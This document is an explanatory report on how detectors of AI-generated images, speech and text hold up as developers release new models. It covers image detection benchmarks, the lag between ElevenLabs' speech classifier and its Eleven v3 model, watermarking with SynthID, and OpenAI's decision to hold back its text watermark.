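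A new architecture does not always remove the traces that older detectors look for. NPR, a detector from 2024, measures the relationships between neighbouring pixels that upsampling creates. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) notes that NPR generalises only while generators keep using upsampling layers in a similar way. 4o image generation apparently still used some similar form of upsampling. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), researchers gave it a blurry picture and asked for the same picture back. It returned a sharp, high-resolution version, and they suspect a built-in upscaling step. NPR recognised 99% of its images, and most of the other existing detectors in the test scored over 95%.

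*GPT-ImgEval* is the closest available test of how well detection held up when OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3, and it found no collapse in detector performance. However, it tested detectors built to recognise AI images in general. Their success shows that 4o images had recognisable traces, but not that OpenAI's classifier had learned those same traces from DALL·E 3.

### Training on older generators and testing on newer ones

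CNN-Spot is an early example of a detector that is less accurate on generators it wasn't trained on. Researchers trained it in 2020 on images from a single GAN called ProGAN. In the comparison in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, it is 100% accurate on ProGAN, 70% to 92% accurate on five other GANs, and 54% to 66% accurate on diffusion models.

A developer or detector company would normally add new generators to the training data as they appear. Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, using 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. Their dataset held about 570,000 AI images and 225,000 real ones. They first trained a classifier on real images and the output of the oldest generator, then added the other generators one at a time in order of release. After each addition, they tested the classifier on all 14.

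The classifier caught at least 96% of a generator's images once the training data included some of them. It still detected them after the researchers added later generators, so a single classifier could learn many kinds of traces.

On the next, still unseen generator, the AUC was usually at least 0.98, but the detection rate at the existing threshold varied much more. For GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model from December 2021, the AUC was perfect, yet the classifier flagged only 15% of the images. Although nearly every GLIDE image scored higher than any real image, most scored below the threshold.

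In a case like GLIDE, a lower threshold would solve the problem while adding almost no false positives. The developer wouldn't need images from the new generator to choose it, because real images are enough to find the lowest threshold with an acceptable false positive rate. A lower threshold does not help when the scores of real and AI images overlap, as in the worked example in the first section.

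In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) extended the design to 36 generators, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX in August 2024. They divided the generators into nine groups of four by release date. At each step they trained detectors on all groups so far and tested them on the next group. They also compressed, blurred, resized and cropped images to imitate the effects of sharing them online.

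The detectors were versions of general-purpose vision models. The best average AUC on the next group of generators was 0.94, with an accuracy of 84%. The smallest model reached an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 73% when the researchers retrained all of it, and 0.78 and 70% when they trained only its final layer. Larger models and fully retrained models performed better on unseen generators.

Two drops don't show in these averages. The larger came when detectors trained on generators up to June 2022 were first tested on three versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. A smaller one came with the preceding generation of diffusion models, including GLIDE and Latent Diffusion. Pellegrini and colleagues mention no drop at the last step, when the new generators were DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and the two FLUX models. For the purpose of detection, DALL·E 3 and its contemporaries apparently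 did not differ much from the earlier diffusion models the detectors had been trained on.

These results differ from those of Epstein and colleagues, who found that training detectors on Latent Diffusion, the direct forerunner of Stable Diffusion, greatly improved their scores on Stable Diffusion. The detectors in *AI-GenBench* had also trained on Latent Diffusion, but their scores still had the larger drop. Grouping the generators in fours may explain part of the difference, since DeepFloyd IF could have lowered the result for its whole group. The simulated compression and resizing may also have removed some of the traces that Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion share.

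### Related versions and new architectures

Some versions of an image generator are much more useful than others for training a detector to recognize later versions. In experiments by Epstein and colleagues, training on version 3 of the commercial generator Midjourney greatly improved detection of versions 4 and 5, but training on version 2 had no comparable effect. Midjourney has not published its architecture, and the researchers took this difference as a sign that it changed considerably between versions 2 and 3. Adobe's Firefly came out in the same month as Midjourney 5 but was harder to detect, even though the classifier had by then been trained on all 13 other generators.

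Thakur and colleagues tested how detectors handle a change of architecture within one product line. They trained five detectors to distinguish human paintings from images by Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both generators remove noise with a U-Net, a type of network that processes an image at several resolutions. They then tested the detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which instead uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

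The researchers tried to keep the subject matter constant by having a program write a description of each of 10,000 human paintings and having Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate a new picture from each description. This produced 1,000 pictures in each of ten art styles. They chose every detector's threshold on images from the older generators and left it unchanged.

| Detector | Detection rate, older models | Detection rate, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | False positive rate, before and after | AUC, before and after |
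|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.3%, 0.2% | 1.00, 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7%, 2.7% | 1.00, 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 4.4%, 4.3% | 0.99, 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 3.5%, 3.7% | 0.99, 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 7.7%, 8.2% | 0.98, 0.80 |

Every detector's detection rate fell by more than 40 percentage points, while false positives hardly changed. The best detector, CLIP ViT-L/14, missed 43% of the new images but still had an AUC of 0.97, so a lower threshold would have caught many of them. A lower threshold would have helped ResNet-18 much less, because its scores for human-made and AI images overlapped far more.

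Even among images from the same model, all five detectors did worst on pictures in the style of Realism and best on Ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style.

The experiment cannot show that the transformer alone caused the decline, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 also processes prompts differently from its predecessors, and the researchers produced its prompts with a procedure they had designed for this test. The detectors were also simple, with a single trained layer on top of a vision model that the researchers left unchanged. In *AI-GenBench*, retraining the whole model usually gave better results on unseen generators.

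A transformer did not cause a similar problem in the study by Epstein and colleagues. Their classifier had an AUC of at least 0.98 on DiT, a diffusion model from December 2022 that also uses a transformer, before it had trained on DiT images. Some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure, since CLIP ViT-L/14 also had a high AUC on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but missed almost half of the images.

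Detection accuracy can also differ widely between generators of the same period. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a study of AI-generated scientific figures, one detector correctly classified 98% of real figures and 95% of figures from OpenAI's GPT, but only 12% of figures from Google's Nano Banana. Detectors trained on one generator's figures did much worse on the other's.

### Detectors on the generators of 2025 and 2026

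The most recent tests include OpenAI's current line of image models. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors, unmodified, on images from 26 generators (14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026) and an equal number of real images. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Three detectors caught at most 0.2% of the AI images, and CNN-Spot caught 9.4%.

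A lower threshold would not have fixed these detectors. Their average precision, which does not depend on a threshold and would be about 50% for guessing, was at most 59.2%. Their scores for real and generated images overlapped, unlike in the GLIDE case described earlier.

Ding and colleagues then trained the same 15 detectors on 5% of the collection, about 240 AI images per generator, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to between 55% and 87%. CNN-Spot, by then a six-year-old design, caught 87% of the AI images but also flagged 17% of the real ones, which would be far too many for a school or newspaper. Still, the results show that the newer generators leave traces a detector can learn. The researchers' own detector, which combines several kinds of evidence, including fine texture, colour and frequency patterns, reached 88.5%. Removing any one of its five specialised image filters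 lowered that figure by 5 to 7 points.

The near-chance results before retraining overstate the effect of newer generators. Ding and colleagues re-saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors could not exploit differences in file format, but this compression can damage traces that some detectors need. For example, the detector NPR recognised 99% of the 4o images in *GPT-ImgEval* but only 5.4% of the AI images in *AIGI-26*. The two tests differed in both generators and file processing, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

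Of the 26 generators tested, the new detector did best on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, with an average precision of 99.9%, and worst on ERNIE-Image, at 83.5%. The GPT-Image-1.5 pictures came from an existing benchmark with its own prompts, so their subject matter may have made them easier to detect. Even so, the result does not support the idea that OpenAI's newer images have become too realistic to detect.

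The decline was smaller in other recent tests. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors, all trained on the same data, on 33 generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024, including GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.961 on all 33 and 0.934 on the 14 newest. The detector with the largest difference averaged 0.915 on all 33 and 0.856 on the 14 newest, which implies an average of about 0.96 on the 19 older generators. Another detector, SPAI, did no worse on the newest ones, averaging 0.822 on all 33 and 0.825 on the 14.

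Chrysidis and colleagues also tested three of those detectors, SPAI, RINE and B-Free, as released, in their study of images from X. B-Free's detection rate fell by 29 percentage points, from 70.7% in early 2023 to 41.7% in late 2025, and RINE's fell by 35 points. The general-purpose AI models in the study also detected a smaller share of the later images, though their rates fell by less. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 dropped from 82.2% to 62.2%. The researchers did not know which generator had made each image, and the kinds of images people posted may have changed over the three years, so the decline cannot be attributed to newer generators alone. It does show how detection would have worsened for a user who kept the same detector.

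### How far the results apply to a developer's own classifier

All these experiments tested academic classifiers, which are meant to separate AI images of any origin from real ones. OpenAI's classifier had the harder task of also separating DALL·E 3 images from those of other AI generators. Academic detectors can become less dependent on particular generators by learning what photographs have in common. For example, the detector in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* learns from the camera settings stored with photographs, and it stayed accurate on diffusion images, while most detectors trained on ProGAN images did not. OpenAI could not have relied on this method for attribution, because an image that does not look like a photograph could come from Google's generator as easily as from OpenAI's.

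OpenAI had a different advantage, early access to its own new models. The academic detectors that failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or the generators in *AIGI-26* were developed without such access. Ding and colleagues needed only about 240 images from each generator to raise CNN-Spot's detection rate from 9.4% to 87%, although a classifier that must also identify which company's model made an image would probably need more.

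## ElevenLabs' speech classifier and the Eleven v3 model

ElevenLabs also had early access to its own models, but its speech classifier still fell behind them. In its 2025 notice, the company warned that the classifier was unreliable on audio from Eleven v3. This is the clearest case of a developer's detector lagging behind its own model, because ElevenLabs built both, reported the problem itself, and had no reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own safety tool. The notice gave no detection rate, so the size of the gap is unknown.

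| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | ElevenLabs launches the AI Speech Classifier |
| January 2024 | The classifier gives a fake Biden robocall a score of 2% |
| June 2025 | ElevenLabs releases an alpha version of Eleven v3 |
| By 28 August 2025 | The classifier's page carries the notice about v3 |
| June 2026 | ElevenLabs starts watermarking audio and launches the Audio Detector |
| 28 September 2026 | ElevenLabs releases Eleven v4 |
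| 17 November 2026 | ElevenLabs announces a trial programming interface for watermark checks |

### From 99% accuracy to 80% recall

The classifier looks for characteristics of ElevenLabs' speech in an uploaded recording and returns the probability that the company's technology produced it. When it launched the classifier in 2023, ElevenLabs reported accuracy of over 99% on unmodified audio and over 90% on audio altered by reverb (added echo) or a codec (software that compresses sound, as in phone calls and MP3 files). Accuracy fell further with more processing, and mixing in other audio tracks also affected the result.

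ElevenLabs planned to extend the classifier to more kinds of altered audio and to speech from other companies' models. In the launch post, it did not mention keeping up with its own future models, which turned out to be the harder problem.

By October 2025, the company's documentation listed 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 claim. On a test set with equal numbers of ElevenLabs and other clips, they imply an accuracy of about 90%. Accuracy could exceed 99% only if ElevenLabs clips made up less than about 5% of the test set.

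ElevenLabs may have used "accuracy" loosely in 2023, or it may have raised the threshold later to avoid false accusations. The classifier may also have already become less accurate on speech from models released between 2023 and 2025. Without knowing which models each test included, one cannot tell whether this explains the lower figure.

At 80% recall, a negative result from the classifier does not rule out ElevenLabs as the source. If a journalist thinks there is an even chance that an unmodified clip came from ElevenLabs, a negative result lowers that chance to about 17%.

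ElevenLabs made no exception for v3 in its October 2025 documentation, even though the classifier's page had carried the notice since at least August. A programmer who read only the documentation would have expected the classifier to flag four out of five v3 clips.

### The Biden robocall

The classifier's best-known failure came in January 2024, well before v3, when New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg ran the state attorney general's copy of the recording through ElevenLabs' classifier, which returned a likelihood of 2%.

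The audio did come from ElevenLabs. The security company Pindrop removed background noise and silence from the call, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared them with samples from 122 speech synthesis systems. It found a 99% likelihood that the call came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. Paul Carpenter, a magician, later confirmed that he had made it with ElevenLabs in less than 20 minutes for $1.

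When Bloomberg gave the classifier Pindrop's cleaned version, the score rose from 2% to 84%. This suggests that the tool can recognise ElevenLabs' audio from a processed file, although a moderator in the company's support channel had written that it needed the raw one. A phone line removes most of the high frequencies in a voice, but enough of the traces apparently remained for the classifier to detect them once Pindrop had removed the noise and silence.

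The two copies may have differed in other ways, though. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing. We tested 4 tools*, points out that Pindrop may not have started from the attorney general's file. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, also ran a copy of the call through ElevenLabs' classifier and concluded that the company's software had probably made it. The result therefore depended heavily on the copy uploaded.

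Tuquero repeated the test in March 2024 for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, again with the attorney general's copy. The result was also 2%, which the tool labelled "very unlikely". Of three other free tools meant to recognise AI speech more broadly, only DeepFake-O-Meter, from Lyu's laboratory, rated the call as likely AI-generated.

| Tool | Result for the robocall |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' classifier | 2%, "very unlikely" |
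| AI or Not | "likely human" |
| PlayHT | error message at every attempt |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | 69.7% likely to be AI-generated |

V.S. Subrahmanian, a Northwestern University computer scientist whose group had tested 14 audio detection tools, told Tuquero that he could not recommend any of them.

The robocall predates v3 by about 17 months, so v3 did not cause this failure. The likely cause is damage to the audio from the phone line and the recording. A single call does not disprove the claim of over 90% accuracy after codec or reverb changes, but it shows that this average may be a poor guide to accuracy on a noisy recording of a phone call, which is often all a journalist has.

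Murphy and colleagues, citing a person familiar with the matter, report that ElevenLabs nevertheless found the user behind the call and suspended the account. The company can trace content back to the user who generated it. Internal records that allow this can work equally well for every model version, but the public cannot search them.

### Why a new speech model leaves different traces

Many speech synthesis systems use one network to turn text into a compact description of the sound and a second to turn that description into a waveform. In some, the description is a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and the second network is called a vocoder. In others, it is a sequence of tokens from a neural codec, and the codec's decoder rebuilds the waveform.

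The second stage can leave traces in everything the system produces, whatever the voice or the words. Many vocoders enlarge a coarse signal step by step, which can leave faint repeating patterns. They may also misalign the waves that make up a natural voice. A neural codec has only a limited set of tokens for each short stretch of sound, so its decoder must fill in the missing detail, and different decoders do this differently. A developer that replaces the vocoder or the codec may therefore change these traces completely, even if the voices sound the same.

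Pindrop's caveat about "similar components" follows from this. Speech generated by two companies' models may share traces if the models use similar components, while speech from two models made by the same company may have few traces in common.

Other traces come from the first stage. Prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) can be too even in a synthetic voice or follow the same contour from sentence to sentence. Systems that generate audio tokens have sampling settings like those of a language model, and a system that avoids improbable tokens may produce speech that varies less than a person's. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2 showed that changing the sampling method alone can lower a text classifier's accuracy to chance. A speech classifier that relies on similar regularities could have the same weakness.

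Eleven v3 probably changed several of these traces at once. According to The Decoder's *Elevenlabs' Eleven v3 lets AI voices whisper, laugh and express emotions naturally*, ElevenLabs rebuilt the model from scratch to make its voices more expressive. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)* also lists support for conversations between several speakers and for more than 70 languages. A classifier trained mostly on a single voice reading aloud would have had few examples of such speech. Whispering is an extreme case because the vocal folds do not vibrate, so a whisper has no melody in the usual sense and any trace in the melody disappears.

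ElevenLabs did not explain in the notice why the classifier failed on v3. The text and image experiments are only indirect evidence about speech, but they suggest that v3 leaves different traces rather than fewer. If so, the company could restore detection by retraining the classifier on v3 recordings.

Retraining once might not have been enough, because v3 kept changing. Reeve reports in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* that users preferred the finished version to the alpha 72% of the time. ElevenLabs would have had to retest a classifier trained on the alpha before relying on it for the finished model.

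Eleven v4 differs even more from earlier models. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes an "entirely new architecture", a new method for capturing a speaker's identity and higher audio fidelity. Users can also add sound effects, such as light rain or a buzzing phone, by typing a tag into the text. ElevenLabs warned in 2023 that mixing other audio into a recording would affect the classifier's result, and v4 can now produce such a mixture by itself.

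### How long the gap lasted

For newly generated audio, the gap lasted about a year, from v3's release in June 2025 until ElevenLabs began watermarking in June 2026. The gap has probably never closed for v3 recordings made during that year. They carry no watermark, and ElevenLabs described the classifier on a 2026 help page as a legacy tool that works only on audio from its "older" speech models.

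ElevenLabs did not list the older models on that page. It introduced the Audio Detector in June 2026, before v4 existed, so "older" most likely meant models before v3. The company may have retrained the classifier on v3, but this is unlikely because it describes the tool as a legacy product.

The classifier's page carried a notice about v3 in August 2025. By November 2026, the notice had disappeared from the page's main text, although ElevenLabs had released another new model in the meantime. Anyone could still use the tool there without logging in. The company's documentation from the same month repeats the 99% and 80% figures without an exception for v3 or v4.

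A recording's date does not show which model produced it, because ElevenLabs keeps older models in service. Startup Digest's *A Major Leap in Emotional and Multilingual Text-to-Speech Tech* reports that when v3 came out, ElevenLabs recommended its v2.5 Turbo and Flash models for live conversations. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a collection of ElevenLabs' announcements, shows that in October 2026 customers of the company's live translation service could still choose v3 or Flash v2.5 instead of the standard v4 Turbo.

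The classifier's overall detection rate therefore depends on how many customers have moved to newer models. Suppose it flags 80% of clips from older models and 10% of clips from v3. It would then flag 66% of all clips if v3 produced a fifth of them, and 45% if v3 produced half. The 10% is invented, but the overall rate would fall as v3's share grew for any v3 detection rate below 80%.

### The Audio Detector of June 2026

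ElevenLabs' replacement for the classifier relies mainly on SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that hides an inaudible pattern in the sound. Fletcher announced in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the company had begun adding it to speech that free users generate. Sood (2026) reported the change on 26 June in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*.

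Fletcher writes that the watermark remains after someone trims a clip, speeds it up, removes its metadata or converts it to another file type. In ElevenLabs' own benchmarks, it had a high detection rate and a low false positive rate, but the announcement gives no numbers to compare with the classifier's 80%.

The new Audio Detector checks for the watermark first and runs the old classifier if it finds none. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the result is positive if either check is positive. The fallback lets the tool recognise some audio from before June 2026, but it also adds the classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly flags about 0.8% of other audio, the rate implied by the company's figures on an evenly split test set, the combined tool would flag at least 80 of 10,000 recordings not made with ElevenLabs.

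Whether the detector can recognise a recording depends on the model, the date and the user's plan.

| Recording | Watermark | Old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older ElevenLabs models, before June 2026 | none | catches about 80% if unmodified |
| Eleven v3, before June 2026 | none | unreliable |
| Speech by free users, after the launch | yes | runs if the watermark is not found |
| Paid plans during the rollout | only for some features at first | depends on the model |
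| Eleven v4 | probably | probably unreliable |
| Other companies' models on ElevenLabs' platform | generally none | not designed for them |

The largest gap in ElevenLabs' watermarking is older audio. According to the company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, no audio from before June 2026 carries a watermark. By January 2024, customers had generated more than 100 years of audio within 12 months. The classifier is the only public ElevenLabs tool that can recognise any of this older audio, so the company can't retire it without losing that coverage.

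The rollout was also incomplete in the summer of 2026. ElevenLabs started with free users' speech and "select paid features", and planned to add all subscription plans and products, including music, sound effects and dubbing, during July. Starting there may have left out some of the riskiest audio at first. In January 2024, users had to pay to clone a voice, as Carpenter did for the robocall. ElevenLabs did not name the paid features on its help page, so it is unclear whether they included voice cloning.

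ElevenLabs also lets customers use other companies' models on its platform, and it generally does not watermark those models' output. A clip from an ElevenLabs account can therefore get a negative result even if the detector is up to date with all of ElevenLabs' own models.

Eleven v4 came out two months after the planned end of the rollout. In documentation from late November 2026, ElevenLabs exempts none of its own models or plans from watermarking, so v4 speech probably carries the watermark. If it does, the new architecture matters much less for the watermark detector than it would for the classifier, because the detector looks for a signal that ElevenLabs deliberately adds. ElevenLabs gives no detection rate for v4 in that documentation.

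Users also have to choose the right tool. The Audio Detector is free but requires an account, whereas the old classifier's page doesn't require one. The old page doesn't read watermarks, so someone who uploads a watermarked v4 clip there gets only the classifier's result.

Google's tools don't fill this gap, although the watermark comes from Google. ElevenLabs explained in *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* that Google's SynthID checks could not yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks. The Audio Detector cannot read the SynthID watermarks of Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, and Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as covered, with Apple to follow. In late November, ElevenLabs was still telling users that no other platform could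 detect its watermarks.

Since 17 November, programmers have been able to use a trial interface to check a recording for the watermark alone. If ElevenLabs can identify the recording, the interface also returns the product, the model and the time of generation, but not the prompt or the account.

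## Why developers do not retrain the detector for every release

ElevenLabs could have made thousands of v3 recordings before June 2025 and retrained its classifier on them. Companies that sell detectors usually have to wait until a new model is public, but the model's developer can start months earlier. ElevenLabs did not explain in its notice about v3 why its classifier lagged, so the evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that developers could keep their classifiers up to date and choose not to.

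### Whether better models rule out detection

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for a technical limit. It proves an upper limit on the AUC (AUROC in the paper) of any detector, however its developer trains it. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human text and the model's text.

TV measures how well the best possible yes-or-no rule could separate AI texts from human texts. A rule could be, for example, "contains the word *quietly*". TV is the largest difference between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that satisfy the same rule, across all possible rules. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

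A detector with a fixed threshold is also a yes-or-no rule, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the AI texts. Applying the same limit at every false positive rate and taking the area under the resulting curve gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

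| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The bound holds for any two sources of text, but applying it to a particular model requires a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. They call this an assumption because estimating the true TV from a limited number of texts is extremely hard.

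They ran two experiments to support it. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the original distribution. In the second, they divided the token vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group's label, and compared the output of the four GPT-2 models with WebText. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger.

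The GPT-2 experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Replacing the vocabulary with five labels discards most of what a detector could use and can only bring the two distributions closer together. Apart from sampling error, the estimates are therefore lower bounds on the true TV, which need not fall when they do. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, while today's chatbots have habits that most writers don't share. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly".

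The same inequality also gives a minimum for TV from a detector's results. The classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, so TV on that material was at least about 0.96. At that TV, the bound would permit an AUC above 0.999. Pangram's results on four models in 2025 similarly imply a TV of at least 0.98. Classifiers trained on Muse-Glimmer's predecessors missed nearly all of its rewrites, so they must have failed for some reason other than a lack of detectable differences.

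These values apply only to the kinds of text in each test. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a model trained to mimic a particular group of people might have a much smaller TV from that group's writing.

### How more text helps

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but consider it too pessimistic for many practical cases. In their example, an investigator collects many posts from a social media account that may be a bot and judges them together. The TV between a collection of AI posts and a collection of human posts is larger than the TV between single posts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. In their analysis, the number of samples needed for a given AUC is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the text required.

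For example, suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's, and the posts don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and a single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. With 25 independent posts per account, a threshold that keeps false positives below 1% catches only 27% of the AI accounts. With 100 posts, a threshold with about 1% false positives catches about 96%.

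Chakraborty and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much later model. Its AUC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as they gave it more text. In another test, a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. Automatic paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer passages.

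More text can therefore make up for part of a version gap, but not always. The mathematical result applies to the best possible detector, which uses the actual probability of each text under both the model and human writing. An outdated classifier may give a new model's text lower scores than human text, as the GPT-2 detector did on OpenAI's challenge set. In that case, more text would increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

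The extra text may also be unavailable. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, also describes the original result as too pessimistic because it ignores the length and number of texts. But a teacher often has only one essay, and its sentences are not independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples and found that detection then needs more samples.

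### What retraining involves

To update a classifier, the developer first generates samples with the new model, which should cover every sampling method and setting that customers will use. It then trains the classifier on these samples together with older models' output and human material, and sets a new threshold using human material held out from training. Finally, it measures the detection rate separately for each model version, including on edited or compressed copies.

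Sadasivan and colleagues state that trained detectors need this kind of update for every new language model. In their tests, without such an update, OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 detector caught 67% of news text from Llama-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, and the larger one caught 65%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. The larger detector had caught 100% of unedited text from an earlier model in the same study.

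A lack of samples is unlikely to stop developers from retraining. About 240 images from each new generator were enough to greatly improve CNN-Spot's detection rate, and a developer could easily generate even the 5,000 articles needed for the Grover detectors. Computing costs are not a convincing explanation either, since Puccetti judged that marking and detecting text costs little compared with generative AI.

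A classifier retrained only on recent models' output may stop detecting output from older ones. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers for OpenAI's latest models, for example, missed nearly all of GPT-4's rewrites. To prevent this, the developer can keep older models' output in the training data, as Epstein and colleagues did with image generators, but it must archive samples from each model before retiring it.

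Alternatively, the developer could train a separate classifier for each version and flag a file if any of them does. This protects the older classifiers from forgetting, but their false positives add up. Ten classifiers with a false positive rate of 1% each could together flag up to 10% of human content. To keep the total at 1%, the developer could limit each one to 0.1%. In the example from the first section, that would raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 and lower the detection rate on the old model from 75% to 46%.

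A single classifier for all versions avoids this problem, but the developer still has to repeat the tests whenever a model changes.

Some detectors need no retraining. They use a language model to calculate how probable a text is and flag texts with unusually high probabilities. Sadasivan and colleagues note that such detectors work best with access to the model that generated the text, which its developer has from the start. In their test on text from Llama-2-13B, a simple probability threshold caught 99.2% of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while four trained detectors caught between 46% and 77%. However, the threshold's detection rate fell to 65% after one automatic paraphrase and 48% after five. A related method based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the language model is about each next token, caught none of the texts even before paraphrasing.

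Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, objects that running all of a company's models on each submitted text would be too expensive and would flag people who happen to write like a model. The Llama test gives some reason to doubt the second objection, but its human texts were all news articles, and the probability method could do worse on other kinds of writing.

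### Companies that detect other developers' models

Pangram updates its detector for models it doesn't own and usually can't sample before release. Anthropic points out that companies like Pangram also lack its watermark key, so they have to rely on patterns in the writing.

Independent tests of Pangram on new models have had mixed results. It caught nearly all the AI passages in the 2025 study by Jabarian and Imas, but only about a fifth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites in the 2026 test by Nakajima and Mizuno. The threshold may explain part of the difference. Jabarian and Imas allowed 1% false positives, whereas Pangram's false positive rate in the later test was 0.02%. A looser threshold might have caught more of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, as it did with mathematical proofs.

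In 2025, Pangram, an outsider, was able to detect new models after their release, so a developer should be able to detect its own new model at least as quickly. But Pangram's result on Muse-Glimmer shows that even a detection company can have a large gap in coverage.

Pangram also has a stronger commercial reason than ElevenLabs to keep its detector current. Its customers pay for detection and may leave if it misses output from the models people currently use. ElevenLabs earns its money from generating speech and offers its classifier free, so an outdated classifier does little direct harm to its sales. This weaker incentive probably explains more of the year-long gap for v3 than any technical difficulty.

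The comparison with Pangram isn't entirely fair to developers, because Pangram doesn't have to identify which company's model wrote a text. ElevenLabs would have to include competitors' latest models in its retraining data so that its detector could still distinguish ElevenLabs speech from theirs.

### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's first text watermark is better evidence about incentives, because the company had a working detector and did not release it. According to its case study for the Partnership on AI, OpenAI hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarking. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) traces the project to Scott Aaronson, a computer science professor who worked on safety at OpenAI for two years. In late 2022, Aaronson said he would give a fuller account of the method within months, but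 none had appeared by August 2024.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year. The Decoder's summary of that report puts its effectiveness at 99.9% given enough text, but doesn't separate missed AI texts from false positives. OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* quotes a person familiar with the project as saying that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

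OpenAI surveyed opinion on the idea in April 2023, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's figures. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

The Decoder reported that nearly a third of users would be put off by a text detector, apparently referring to the same result, but left out the condition about a rival. With that condition, the figure measures how many users OpenAI might lose by acting alone, not how they would react if every major chatbot had a watermark.

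OpenAI gave its reasons in an update to its May 2024 announcement, which it posted the day The Decoder's article came out. It called the watermark highly accurate and even effective against local changes such as paraphrasing. But people could remove the watermark by translating the text, rewording the text with another model, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI concluded that this made the watermark "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". It had also prioritized images and audio, which it considered riskier.

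OpenAI also worried about false positives, because even a low rate produces many wrong flags when people check enough text. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate, for example, would wrongly flag 10,000 of ten million human-written essays. OpenAI was investigating signed metadata for text partly because a valid signature cannot produce a false positive.

Another concern was that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because even if it correctly found that a student had used ChatGPT to improve their English, a teacher might treat the result as proof of cheating.

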